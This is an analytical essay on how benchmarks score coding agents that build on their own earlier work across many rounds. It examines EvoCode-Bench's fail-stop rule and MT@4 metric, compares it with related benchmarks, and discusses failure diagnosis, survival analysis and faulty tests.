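# Fail-stop scoring and recovery tests in benchmarks of agents that build on their own work

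## How benchmarks test agents that build on their own earlier work

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files and run commands, and it decides when it has finished. Developers use agents such as Claude Code and Codex by asking for software changes in ordinary language. A benchmark measures how well an agent does this on a fixed set of tasks, usually with automatic tests that check whether each attempt succeeded.

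Most coding benchmarks set one task at a time. SWE-bench, the usual point of comparison, gives the agent a human-written codebase and a reported problem to fix. It then runs tests the agent has not seen, including some that failed before the fix and should now pass, and others that already passed and should still pass. The agent gets one result, and the next task starts from a clean codebase, so any mess the agent left in the code does not affect later tasks. *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, which introduces the SWE-STEP evaluation framework, objects that real changes persist and that later work depends on every new line of code.

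A newer group of benchmarks gives the agent a series of requests and makes it build on its own earlier work, including any flaws, to meet each one. The *artefact* is what the agent builds and keeps changing, usually a codebase (called a "workspace" in some papers). A *round* is one request and the agent's work on it, also called a turn, request, checkpoint or milestone. A *trial* is one run of one agent through the rounds of one task.

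### A task in fifteen rounds

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. One of the longest is to write dpipe, a command-line program in Go that processes tables of data.

Round 1 is already a real job. The program has to read CSV files, check each row against a schema, apply transformations in a set order, and write output that is identical to the last bit every time. It also has to record enough about each run for someone else to reproduce it. Most later rounds add something, such as a command that compares two versions of the data or one that writes a changelog. But some of them overturn what an earlier round asked for:

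- Round 5 changes the checksums, the short strings that let a user see whether a file has changed. Until then dpipe keeps them in the SHA-256 format, in separate "sidecar" files. From round 5 they must be in the BLAKE2b-256 format and sit in the manifest, the program's own record file.
- Round 7 corrects the lineage records, which show what data came from where. Scanning a directory should no longer make that directory count as an input.
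- Round 10 abolishes the manifest field `blake2b` and puts two fields, `checksum` and `algorithm`, in its place.
- Round 15 changes the hash that dpipe computes for each row of a snapshot from MD5 to SHA-256, and adds a small transformation that attaches a constant tag.

Round 15 requires only a small edit, but its tests cover the whole program. Shen and colleagues list several ways an agent can get the new hash right and still fail. It might have left the field names from round 10 inconsistent or lost the lineage correction from round 7. It might also bring back the old sidecar files, which seems an easy mistake because the program needs SHA-256 again, but only for snapshot rows.

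Tests of this kind form a *cumulative verifier*, a test suite that checks, after each round, every requirement still in force. When round 10 abolishes the `blake2b` field, the benchmark replaces the checks that required it with checks for the new pair. An artefact is *valid* at a given round if it passes that round's cumulative verifier, so code that was valid at round 9 can become invalid at round 10 without being changed.

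A *regression* is behaviour that worked after an earlier round and that a later edit broke. For example, it is a regression if the agent's work on round 15 makes directories count as inputs again. An agent that keeps writing `blake2b` after round 10 has broken nothing, and Shen and colleagues label that failure stale superseded behaviour. A feature that never worked cannot regress either. Telling these cases apart requires the earlier test results as well as the current ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) count a regression only where a test passed before the agent's submission and fails after it. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) re-run one older test after each new request, and they warn that a failure may mean either that a later edit broke the feature or that the agent never built it.

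The *harness* is the software that delivers the requests, runs the agent, runs the tests and records the results. Shen and colleagues adapted an existing one, Harbor, which expected a single instruction and a single check. In their version Harbor waits at the end of each round for the agent to signal that it is done, loads that round's tests, records a pass or a fail, and then either sends the next request or stops. (Several of these papers also use "harness" for the layer that connects a model to its tools, such as Terminus-2 or OpenCode. That layer is part of the agent being tested.)

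Each round of dpipe also comes with a correct solution, a script that makes only that round's changes. Running the scripts for rounds 1 to 9 in order produces a *reference state*, an artefact built from the benchmark's own correct solutions. Shen and colleagues use these scripts to check the task itself, and release nothing until the reference state passes the verifier at every round. In a separate measurement, they use the scripts to start an agent at round 10 on known-good code.

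### Testing artefacts that all look different

Two agents that have made no mistakes may have very different code by round 10, and neither agent's code has to resemble the reference. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when a benchmark takes its requests and tests from a real project, small differences pile up until the project's tests no longer fit the agent's code, even where that code is correct.

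These benchmarks avoid this problem by testing the program only from outside. The StaminaBench agent builds a REST server, a program that answers structured requests over the web, and then changes it over 100 further turns. The test harness connects to the server through one network port and does not inspect the code. A program generates the tests from a formal description of what the server should currently do, so the series can be as long as the budget allows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) likewise tests solutions to its hand-written problems only through the command line or a served interface. In EvoWeb, a second AI agent opens the finished web application in a browser and tries it out. The EvoCode-Bench tests run the program and compare its output, without inspecting function names or file layout.

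Two other benchmarks are built from real project histories. For BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta cut the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each, and they grade the agent with the tests the original developers added. They had a language model write each request from those tests so that the two would match, and released a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every test at every step. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone* (some papers cite it under its earlier name, EvoClaw), group the commits of seven projects into milestones and record which milestones depend on which. A milestone becomes available once the agent has finished the ones it depends on, so the requests don't have to form a single chain.

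All of these benchmarks carry the artefact over from round to round, but only some carry over the conversation. In EvoCode-Bench and EvoWeb, the agent keeps its earlier exchanges. BOBA-Bench and SlopCodeBench start a new conversation each round, so the agent can learn about its earlier work only from the code it finds. An agent at round 15 of something like dpipe would then have to work out the lineage rule from the files, because the rule won't be repeated. This difference seems large enough that scores from the two kinds of benchmark should not be listed together without a note.

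### What happens when a round fails

Suppose that at round 5 the agent writes the new checksums into the manifest but forgets to stop writing the old sidecar files. It signals that it is done, but its work fails verification. The benchmark's designer must have chosen beforehand among four ways to handle the ten remaining requests.

Under *fail-stop scoring*, the trial ends when the agent fails. An agent that fails in round 5 keeps its credit for rounds 1 to 4 and gets zero for round 5 and everything after it. Shen and colleagues chose this method to measure how long an agent keeps its own work valid, separately from how well it repairs damage. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing, where Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider used it in 1983 for a processor that halts when it fails, before it can pass wrong results to the rest of the system. Such a processor halts itself, whereas in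 a benchmark the scorer halts the trial, just after the agent has declared the round finished.

A benchmark can **carry on with the broken artefact** and give the agent round 6 as usual. The sidecar files are still there, and unless the agent happens to remove them, a cumulative verifier will fail every later round too, even if the agent fulfils every new request. A designer who takes this option therefore needs a second count that covers only the new request. Orlanski and colleagues report one, "correct in isolation", which leaves out the tests inherited from earlier rounds.

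The harness can swap in a reference state, replacing the agent's artefact with the benchmark's own correct version of round 5 before the agent starts round 6. This gives every round a fair start, but the agent no longer has to build on its own earlier decisions, which is why Shen and colleagues rejected the idea for their main score. Each of their reference scripts makes one round's changes on top of the reference code, and the agent's code may look nothing like it, so a designer would probably have to replace the whole artefact rather than patch the part that failed.

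**Allow a repair.** The agent learns that the round failed and tries again. The designer must decide how many attempts to allow and how much to reveal about the failure. StaminaBench can send anything from a bare notice that tests failed to the specific checks that went wrong. *Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 web-development projects, allows one further attempt and passes on the error messages. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) allows two revisions after a failed stage. If the last permitted attempt also fails, the designer must still choose among the other three options. Web-Bench and StaminaBench both end the trial at that point.

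The table gives the rule behind each benchmark's ordinary run, and then what its authors measure alongside it.

| Benchmark | Source | Rounds per task | When a round fails | Measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCode-Bench | Shen and colleagues | 5–15 | End the trial | Single rounds from a reference state |
| StaminaBench | Sobal and colleagues | First build plus 100 changes | Up to two repair attempts, then end the trial | The same trials with no repair allowed |
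| Web-Bench | Xu and colleagues | 20 | One repair attempt, then end the trial | Tasks passed before any failure |
| SlopCodeBench | Orlanski and colleagues | 3–8 | Carry on | Each round without the inherited tests |
| SWE-Milestone | Deng and colleagues | 9–23 | Carry on | Single milestones from the project's own code |
| BOBA-Bench | Cuadron and Gupta | 20 | Carry on | Requests on human-written code; one repair attempt |
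| EvoWeb | Nukrai and colleagues | 10 | Carry on, then apply stopping rules to the recorded results | Scores with no stopping and with the strictest stopping |

None of the seven benchmarks replaces the agent's work with a reference state as its main rule, although Orlanski and colleagues imply that some other iterative benchmarks replace the agent's code between rounds.

Nukrai and colleagues classify StaminaBench and Web-Bench as "fail-stop" in their own comparison of benchmarks. Both end the trial after a failure, but normally only once the agent has had a chance to repair its work, so any comparison with EvoCode-Bench depends on the number of retries allowed. With zero retries, StaminaBench is plain fail-stop. SlopCodeBench's scoring also resembles fail-stop, because it gives zero for all remaining rounds if the agent's run breaks down partway through a problem, but merely failing a round's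 tests does not trigger this.

EvoWeb's rule differs from the others. Nukrai and colleagues run all ten requests, even if earlier ones fail, and give each a mark between 0 and 1 from its browser tests. They then work out where a user with a given level of patience would have left. A user who accepts nothing below 0.8, for example, leaves at the first request that scores lower, and later requests count for nothing. They repeat the calculation for every threshold from 0 to 1 and average the results. At 0 the user never leaves, which is the same as carrying on after a failure. At 1 the user leaves at the first imperfect request, which is nearly the same as fail-stop scoring, except that the failed request keeps its partial marks in the main score.

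They can do this because they have all ten results. A designer who lets every trial run to the end, and tells the agent nothing about its failures, can later calculate a fail-stop score from the same records. Full-run results can't be calculated from fail-stop trials, because a trial that ended at round 5 has no data on round 6.

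## The fail-stop rule and the case for it

EvoCode-Bench uses a strict form of fail-stop scoring in which the agent gets one try at each round and earns nothing for a nearly correct one. Shen and colleagues also explain at some length why they chose the rule, so their benchmark is a good case for examining how it works and whether their reasons are sound.

### One trial, step by step

The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one of the shorter tasks, which is to write buildctl, a command-line program in Go that builds software from a list of targets. The task has eight rounds, and a trial goes like this:

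1. Harbor starts a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with the languages and libraries the task needs, and opens one session with the agent. Both last until the trial ends.
2. Harbor sends the first request. Among other things, buildctl must work out the order in which to build its targets, run independent ones in parallel and reuse cached results. The agent can run any shell command it likes, and it decides when it is done.
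3. Harbor copies in the round 1 tests, 24 of them, and runs them against the program. It then removes them so that the agent can't read them.
4. If every test passes, the round's reward is 1 and Harbor sends the second request, which lets one build file import another. If any test fails, the reward is 0 and the trial is over.
5. Each later round repeats these steps in the same container and the same session, with a new verifier.

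In round 1, the user asked for buildctl to keep building independent targets when one fails. In round 5, they reverse this basic requirement, and buildctl must now start no new targets after a failure unless it is run with the `--keep-going` flag. The round 5 verifier tests the new behaviour instead of the old, and still tests the caching, sorting and imports.

The trial ends only if the program fails the tests when the agent signals that it has finished a round. Until then, nothing the agent does counts against it, so it can break the imports, notice, and fix them. The score therefore rewards repairs, but only those the agent makes before it submits its work.

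The rule also increases the damage a technical fault can do to an agent's score. Harbor saves the trial's state after each round, so the researchers can resume it after a crash. But *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* warns that machine problems, such as a container running short of computing power, can corrupt the scores. If such a fault makes one test fail in round 2 of buildctl, the agent loses seven rounds of credit.

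### From rewards to MT@4

Write r(i) for the reward in round i, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail or for a round that never ran. The score of a single trial with N rounds is

S = (1/N) × [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)]

An agent that fails round 5 of the fifteen-round dpipe task has passed four rounds, so it scores 4/15, or about 0.27.

The main score, MT@4, uses four independent attempts at each task. It takes the best reward from the four attempts in each round, adds these rewards up, divides by N, and averages the result over all tasks. Shen and colleagues also report full-task completion, the share of tasks in which at least one attempt passed the final round.

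Taking the best reward round by round sounds as if it might combine the good parts of different attempts. Under fail-stop scoring it can't. Let L be the number of rounds that an attempt passes before its first failure. Its rewards are 1 up to round L and 0 from then on, and they never rise again. So at least one of the four attempts has a 1 in round i exactly when i is no greater than the largest of the four values of L. The number of rounds that earn credit is therefore that largest L, and

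MT@4 = the average over tasks of (longest valid run among the four attempts) / N

Suppose four attempts at dpipe pass 4, 2, 9 and 4 rounds. The task contributes 9/15, or 0.60, to the average, while the mean of the four single-trial scores is only 0.32. MT@4 therefore describes an agent's best attempt, not its typical one. Sobal and colleagues define stamina as the number of consecutive requests an agent can handle before it fails. MT@4 is the same quantity, except that it takes the best attempt and divides by N.

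The formula can give too high a score if trials continue after a failure. If one attempt fails only round 5 and another fails only round 10, every round has a pass from at least one of them, so the formula gives a perfect 15/15 even though neither attempt kept its artefact valid throughout. To get the correct MT@4 from such trials, a designer has to set every reward after an attempt's first failure to zero before comparing the attempts.

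### The results from spring 2026

In May 2026, Shen and colleagues published results for 13 agents on their 26 tasks, which total 227 rounds. Each agent used a different language model in the same Terminus-2 layer, with the same prompt. Half the tasks are construction jobs like dpipe. The others improve existing software after a review, move a legacy system to a new design, or overturn a core assumption partway through. Every task includes at least one correction to earlier behaviour and at least one outright reversal.

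Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an MT@4 of 54.0, followed by GPT-5.5 with 52.4. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 11 of the 26 tasks (42.3%), and GPT-5.5 completed 10 (38.5%). No other agent earned half of the available credit.

The last column of the table follows from the published scores. An MT@4 of 54.0 equals full credit on about 14 of the 26 tasks. Opus 4.7 completed 11 tasks, so it earned only about 3 tasks' worth of credit on the other 15, an average of about 20% of the rounds in each.

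| Agent | MT@4 | Tasks completed (of 26) | Average share of rounds passed on the other tasks, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 11 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 10 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 9 | 14% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 4 | 25% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 31.9 | 6 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6 | 5 | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 29.4 | 4 | 17% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3 | 3 | 7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 13.7 | 3 | 2% |
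| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.4 | 0 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 0 | 5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.7 | 0 | 4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1.9 | 0 | 2% |

The table suggests that Opus 4.7's best attempt at a task either got all the way through or failed early, on average after about a fifth of the task. That is about two rounds, since the tasks average just under nine. Its score of 54.0 therefore probably doesn't mean that it usually lasts for about half of a task.

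The 13 agents did much better on the four tasks that keep their requirements in a specification file, averaging 50.1 against about 21 on tasks where the requirements came only in the requests. Opus 4.6 completed all four. The file was part of these tasks, so every agent had it. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* instead describes the result as if some agents had chosen to track requirements in a document, and concludes that doing so more than doubled their success. Shen and colleagues say that four tasks are too few to show whether the file caused the better scores.

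All of these models are now some way behind the best, and there seem to be no published EvoCode-Bench results for newer ones. Nukrai and colleagues tested several newer models in October 2026, including Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, but they used EvoWeb. Its scores can't be converted to EvoCode-Bench scores because it tests web applications and gives partial marks. The figures above are best read as a record of how one set of models performed in spring 2026, and as an example of how the scoring works in practice.

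### The argument for stopping

Shen and colleagues want to know whether an agent can keep its own artefact valid as the requirements change. For that purpose, the first failure clearly marks when the artefact stopped meeting every requirement in force.

They think that failures after this point are much harder to interpret. Suppose that an agent fails round 5 of dpipe, continues, and also fails round 10. It may have maintained its code badly in between, it may have tried and failed to repair the damage from round 5, or round 10 may have been too hard for it, whatever state the code was in. A zero for round 10 is consistent with all of these, so a score that included it would mix maintenance, repair and the difficulty of new work.

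They add that later requests are hard to interpret once the artefact is invalid. For example, round 10 of dpipe asks the agent to replace the manifest field `blake2b` with two new ones. If the agent failed round 5 because it never put the new checksums in the manifest, there is no such field to replace. Damage can also spread to unrelated requests. Shen and colleagues mention broken builds, corrupted schemas and missing dependencies, any of which could make every later round fail and hide the original cause.

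The way they wrote their tests gives another reason for the fail-stop rule, although they don't use it as one. An agent's code may look nothing like the reference solution, so the tests for each round can assume only that the agent passed the tests for all earlier rounds. After a failure, that assumption is false. A later test might, for instance, prepare its data with a command that the agent never got working, and its result would then be very weak evidence of whether the new feature works.

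In an appendix, Shen and colleagues explain why they rejected two other designs:

- **Carrying on after a failure** would give them more data from each task, but the data would reflect old damage as well as the new request. They considered this unsuitable for diagnosis, and allow that it might be useful for studying recovery.
- **Swapping in the reference state** after a failure would show how hard each round is. But besides cutting the agent off from its own earlier work, it would raise the score because of code that the agent didn't write.

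Shen and colleagues concede that fail-stop scoring "may underestimate agents capable of recovering from errors". An agent might repair its artefact after seeing what went wrong, ask a question, or start again from a clean state. They regard these as different abilities from persistence, and recommend that any benchmark measuring recovery use a separate protocol and keep the result out of the main score.

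Their single-round score starts the agent on known-good code, so the agent has nothing to recover from. They also suggest that this score partly makes up for the omission, but it's hard to see how.

### Does the trial have to end?

The argument is a good reason to exclude everything after the first failure from the persistence score, but a much weaker reason not to collect that data.

Nothing an agent does in round 6 can change its result in round 5, so a designer can let the trial continue after a failure and still calculate MT@4 afterwards, much as Nukrai and colleagues do with their stopping rules. Harbor already has separate settings for the rounds it runs and the rounds it scores, which Shen and colleagues added for debugging and side experiments. A designer would still have to switch off the stop, but the software doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle.

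The results from later rounds would still be ambiguous, as Shen and colleagues say. Cuadron and Gupta accept this, writing that when a benchmark carries failed work forward, an agent may fail a later request because its own code is hard to extend or because that code still contains an unchecked mistake. To measure the ambiguity, they give agents the same later request on human-written code, on agent-written code that passed its tests, and on agent-written code that nobody verified. This takes more work than stopping after a failure.

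The ambiguity also varies a lot between failures. There is little to learn from round 6 if dpipe no longer compiles, but if the agent only forgot to stop writing the old sidecar files, the command it adds in round 6 can still work, and a test can show this. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* reports that agents often pass more than 80% of the individual checks in rounds that count as failures. If so, a fair number of the artefacts from these rounds are probably closer to the sidecar case than to the program that won't compile. A benchmark that always stops after a failed round can't show which ones were still fit to build on.

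Fail-stop scoring also can't distinguish an agent that recovers from one that doesn't. An agent that notices the leftover sidecar files at the start of round 6 and deletes them gets the same 4/15 as one that leaves them there for the next ten rounds. The equal scores are correct as a measure of how long each agent kept the artefact valid, but someone choosing between the agents would want to know which one deleted the files. Nukrai and colleagues point out that stopping at the first failure amounts to assuming a user who abandons the project straight away. Shen and colleagues don't claim that real users do this, and their case for the rule doesn't depend on it. But the assumption makes MT@4 a poor guide to how long a person could usefully work with an agent.

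Cost seems a better reason to stop, although Shen and colleagues don't offer it as one. Their multi-round trials used about 24.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Their published pass rates imply that even the longest of the four attempts covered only about a third of a task's rounds on average, including the round it failed. Running every trial to the end would have taken at least about three times as many rounds. Later rounds also tend to use more tokens because the conversation keeps growing, so the cost might have increased even more than the number of rounds.

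A designer can sample what happens after a failure with less compute than running every trial to the end takes. They could run one attempt in four to the end and stop the others at the first failure. They could also stop every trial at the first failure but save the container, so that someone can test repair later. Harbor can already save a checkpoint after each round. A designer who does let trials continue should first check that the later tests still make sense on an invalid artefact. EvoCode-Bench designed its later tests on the assumption that they would never run on one.

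A hard stop is reasonable when money is short or when later tests depend on passing earlier ones. Otherwise, a designer has little reason to discard the remaining rounds.

### What went wrong in the failed rounds

Shen and colleagues also defend the rule as an aid to diagnosis, because it identifies one failed round in each unsuccessful trial, and the artefact had passed everything just before that round. They then tried to find out what had gone wrong in each case.

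For every round that an agent attempted and failed, they assembled a file of evidence with the test output at the top, followed by the current and earlier requests and parts of the tests and the reference solution. They left out the zeros for rounds that never ran. A language model read each file and chose one main label, with the option of adding secondary ones:

| Label | Meaning | Example in dpipe |
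|---|---|---|
| Missed active requirement | The artefact lacks behaviour that this round requires | The new command in round 10 doesn't work |
| Regression | A later edit broke behaviour that an earlier round had established | Work on snapshots breaks the schema validation |
| Stale superseded behaviour | The artefact keeps something that a later request replaced | The manifest still contains `blake2b` after round 10 |
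| Context loss | The agent ignored earlier files, corrections or decisions it needed | A corrected default setting disappears |
| Environment or tooling failure | The tests can't exercise the program properly | The program no longer builds |

The model could also answer "unknown", and the researchers left unknown and low-confidence cases out of the percentages. They reviewed all the labels from the multi-round trials themselves and confirmed every one they accepted. This review probably caught gross errors, but a reviewer who sees a proposed label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one on their own. The distinction between a missed requirement and context loss seems especially open to interpretation.

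Shen and colleagues divided the agents into three tiers by MT@4, and in every tier the label "missed active requirement" covered 87–90% of failures. In most failed rounds, the main problem was that something the round required was missing or didn't work. This is evidence against the argument in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that agents rarely fail because they can't build the feature. The paper calls regressions "the real bottleneck" and attributes the 87–90% range to the weakest agents only.

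The less common labels are more interesting, but their counts are small. Regressions made up 35% of the top tier's failures in round 2 (6 of 17), and stale behaviour made up 23% of the middle tier's failures in round 5 (5 of 22). Shen and colleagues also report 28.6% for stale behaviour in the middle tier. That can't be a share of all the tier's failures if at least 87% of them were missed requirements, so it must describe some smaller group, which they don't define. These figures show that strong agents sometimes break their own working code, but the counts are too small to rank agents by how often they do it.

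A label that covers nearly nine failures in ten isn't much help to a developer, because it groups together agents that misread the request, agents that understood it but wrote a bug, and agents that got a single output format wrong. Each failure also gets only one main label, so if an agent leaves out part of the new feature and breaks an old one in the same round, the regression may appear only as a secondary label, or not at all. The percentages may therefore understate how common regressions are.

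The test results could give a more detailed answer without a language model. When an agent reaches round 10, its artefact has just passed every test for round 9. If an unchanged check from round 9 now fails, the agent has broken something that worked. If a new check fails, the agent has missed a new requirement or kept old behaviour that should have changed, and the program's output will often show which. EvoCode-Bench runs all its checks even after one has failed, so it should already produce the results needed for this analysis. The designer would need to keep each check's name stable from round to round and re-run surprising failures in case the test itself is unreliable. The benchmark could then report separately how many old and new checks failed in each round.

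The diagnostic value of the first failure doesn't depend on ending the trial. If the trial continues and the harness records every round, the designer can still find the first failure and the fully passing round before it, and examine them the same way. But the location of the failure doesn't explain it. An agent can pass nine rounds with code so tangled that the tenth is nearly impossible, or it can write clean code and receive a request it would have failed anyway. Separating these cases requires giving the agent the same request on different code.

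Stopping makes weaker agents harder to diagnose. Regressions accounted for 2.4% of the labelled failures in rounds that only added something, and 11.2% in rounds that corrected earlier behaviour. In rounds that reversed an earlier requirement, stale behaviour accounted for 14.9%. Weak agents seldom got far enough to meet many corrections or reversals. In the bottom tier, 57.4% of failures came in the first fifth of the task, against 14.4% in the top tier. (These shares cover 3,342 failures, but there were only 1,352 full attempts, so they seem to include fragments of interrupted runs.) Shen and colleagues acknowledge that stopping cuts the weaker agents' record short and explains part of the difference between the tiers. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, passed 2% of its rounds even on its best attempts, so its trials contain almost no evidence of how it handles a user who changes their mind.

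## How to read a fail-stop score

A fail-stop trial measures how many rounds an agent passes before its first failure. Statisticians call this time-to-event data and study it with survival analysis, which they also use to study how long patients live and machines run. Its most useful concept for these benchmarks is the *hazard*, the chance of failing a round among trials that passed every earlier round.

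In the simplest case, the hazard is the same number, h, in every round. The agent then passes round 1 with probability 1 − h, and it passes all of the first i rounds with probability (1 − h)^i. The score counts the rounds passed and divides by N, so its expected value is

E[S] = (1/N) × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)^N]

The table works this out for the shortest and longest tasks in EvoCode-Bench.

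| Chance of failing each round | Expected score, 5 rounds | Chance of finishing 5 rounds | Expected score, 15 rounds | Chance of finishing 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 90% | 0.85 | 74% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 77% | 0.68 | 46% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 59% | 0.48 | 21% |
| 20% | 0.54 | 33% | 0.26 | 4% |

An agent with a 10% hazard is equally reliable in both tasks, but it scores 0.74 on the short one and 0.48 on the long one. Dividing by N puts every score between 0 and 1 but does not remove the effect of length. Adding a few long tasks to a benchmark will probably lower every agent's average, even though no agent has become worse.

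The hazard is easier to compare across benchmarks. Its estimate is the number of failures divided by the number of rounds attempted. The four dpipe attempts in the earlier example passed 4, 2, 9 and 4 rounds, and each then failed one. That makes 4 failures in 23 attempted rounds, or a hazard of about 17%. An attempt that finishes the task adds its rounds to the total but no failure.

A constant hazard is an assumption, though it fits at least one large benchmark, where Cuadron and Gupta found a fairly steady failure rate of 3–6% per request. If the hazard varies, agents with the same score can complete different shares of their trials. Suppose one agent fails round 1 of a ten-round task half the time but never fails after that, while another has a 13% chance of failing every round. Both score about 0.50, but the first finishes half of its trials and the second about a quarter.

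### The zeros after a failure

An agent that fails round 5 of dpipe gets eleven zeros, but only the zero for round 5 records an observed failure. The fail-stop rule assigns the other ten, so they don't show whether the agent could have completed those rounds.

Under fail-stop scoring, the pass rate for a single round also depends on the rounds before it. Shen and colleagues report a pass rate of 7.7% at round 10, pooled over all 13 agents. This is the share of cases in which the best of four attempts passed all of the first ten rounds. It is easy to confuse with the success rate among agents that tried round 10, which would be much higher.

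Trials that finish also give incomplete information. An agent that passes all five rounds of a five-round task scores 1.0, which makes it look perfect, but the trial shows only that its first failure would have come sometime after round 5. Statisticians call such a result *right-censored*.

The Kaplan–Meier curve is the standard tool for fail-stop results from tasks of different lengths. Each round's pass rate is the share of trials attempting that round that passed it, and the curve's value at a round is the product of the pass rates up to and including that round. A trial that passes all five rounds of a five-round task drops out after round 5 without counting as a failure. The calculation assumes that short tasks are otherwise like long ones, which is doubtful in a benchmark where their content also differs. The area under the curve up to round N is the average number of rounds passed,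 so if every task has N rounds, the fail-stop score is this area divided by N.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these methods to a task much simpler than coding. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent either waited or took the smaller reward. Taking the reward ended the trial and counted as a failure. They ran 84,540 trials on eight models, all now well behind the best. They varied the persona each agent had to play, whether it saw its peers' choices, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

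About 17% of the trials ended early. The hazard had a different shape in different models:

- It stayed nearly flat in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a later one.

Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a regression with one row per step of each trial. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failing at a given step by 8.65, while seeing the peers' choices made almost no difference.

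These results probably don't carry over to coding, because the agents failed by choice and had no artefact to maintain, but the method does. A benchmark designer could fit the same regression with one row per attempted round, using the round's number and whether it adds, corrects or reverses something as predictors. This would show which kinds of request raise the hazard, and would use every trial up to the point where it stopped.

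### Where the hard round falls

The score also depends on the order of the rounds. Take a ten-round task in which the agent has a 95% chance of passing nine of the rounds and a 30% chance of passing the other one. The agent finishes the task 19% of the time wherever the hard round comes, but its expected score changes a great deal:

| Position of the hard round | Expected score | Chance of finishing |
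|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 19% |
| Fifth | 0.48 | 19% |
| Last | 0.72 | 19% |

If the benchmark scored every round separately from a valid starting point, the average would be 0.885 in all three cases. Designers can't always reorder the rounds to check for this effect, since a correction has to come after what it corrects. But they can report the score alongside the completion rate, which doesn't depend on the order in this example.

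The first round of EvoCode-Bench is hard by design because each task begins with a substantial build. Only 46.7% of the 338 agent-task pairs had at least one attempt out of four that passed round 1. In the other 53%, the agent scored zero for the whole task before it had anything to maintain. The 13 agents have an average MT@4 of 25.3, and all of that credit comes from the pairs that passed round 1, which therefore average about 54.

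A large part of what MT@4 measures is whether an agent can build a working first version, which is useful to know but isn't persistence. MiMo-V2.5-Pro is an extreme case, with 60% of its multi-round failures in round 1. A designer who cares mainly about persistence could report the round 1 pass rate and, separately, the average score among trials that passed round 1. Both numbers are needed because the average would compare agents on somewhat different sets of tasks.

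### When the tests reject correct work

Fail-stop scoring magnifies the effect of faulty tests. If the tests wrongly reject 2% of correct rounds, at random, an agent that never makes a mistake has a hazard of 2%, all of it due to the tests. It finishes a 15-round task only 74% of the time and scores about 0.85 on average. If the benchmark scored every round separately, the same agent would get 0.98.

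Faulty tests lower the scores of better agents more, which narrows the gap between strong and weak agents. The same faulty tests lower the score of an agent with a 5% hazard of its own from 0.68 to 0.59, and that of an agent with a 20% hazard from 0.26 to 0.24.

Audits published in 2026 suggest that an error rate near 2% is realistic, but they count different things. Some count flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because the tests demand details that the request never mentions. An earlier audit, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, examined the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. These shares are too high to use as a hazard,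 because an overly strict test rejects only the correct solutions that don't meet its extra requirements.

Other audits measure the share of failures that were wrong. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one agent plants a bug and writes a test for it, and another tries to fix the bug. Two of the researchers examined 50 failed repairs by hand and found that the test had rejected a legitimate fix in three of them, or 6%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 16%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts that share at 15.3% across five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and other software. Most of those errors came from the scoring, and the rest came from broken tasks, such as one that needed a search engine that no longer worked.

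A designer needs to know what share of correct rounds the tests reject, which can be roughly estimated from Cuadron and Gupta's records. Their ten agents' first attempts covered 55,545 requests, of which 4,787 failed. They had language models investigate the failures, and the models traced 795 to a test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. If the agents' work was otherwise correct in those cases, the tests rejected about 1.5% of correctly handled requests (795 out of 51,553). No human checked the labels, so the estimate could be off by quite a bit. The benchmark's builders had three families of models compare every specification with its tests before release, so a less carefully checked benchmark would probably reject more correct work.

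At that rate, a flawless agent would get through 20 requests without a recorded failure about 73% of the time if the errors fell at random. But the errors probably cluster in a few badly specified requests, in which case more chains would have none.

Taking the best of four attempts helps with some test errors. If a test fails at random, such as when a server starts slowly, the other attempts will usually pass. With a 2% random error rate in each round, at least one of four flawless attempts finishes 15 rounds more than 99% of the time. But if a test requires one particular error message, every attempt that words the message differently will fail, and four attempts by the same agent may well word it the same way.

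Random errors also become more common later in a task, because a cumulative verifier adds checks every round. Suppose each round adds 20 checks, and each check wrongly fails once in 10,000 runs. By round 15, the verifier has 300 checks and rejects about 3% of correct work. An agent that makes no mistakes has a 79% chance of finishing all 15 rounds.

Shen and colleagues had reviewers trace every check to a requirement still in force and ask whether a competent solution that differs from the reference could pass. Running the reference solutions can't answer the second question, because it shows only that there is at least one way to pass.

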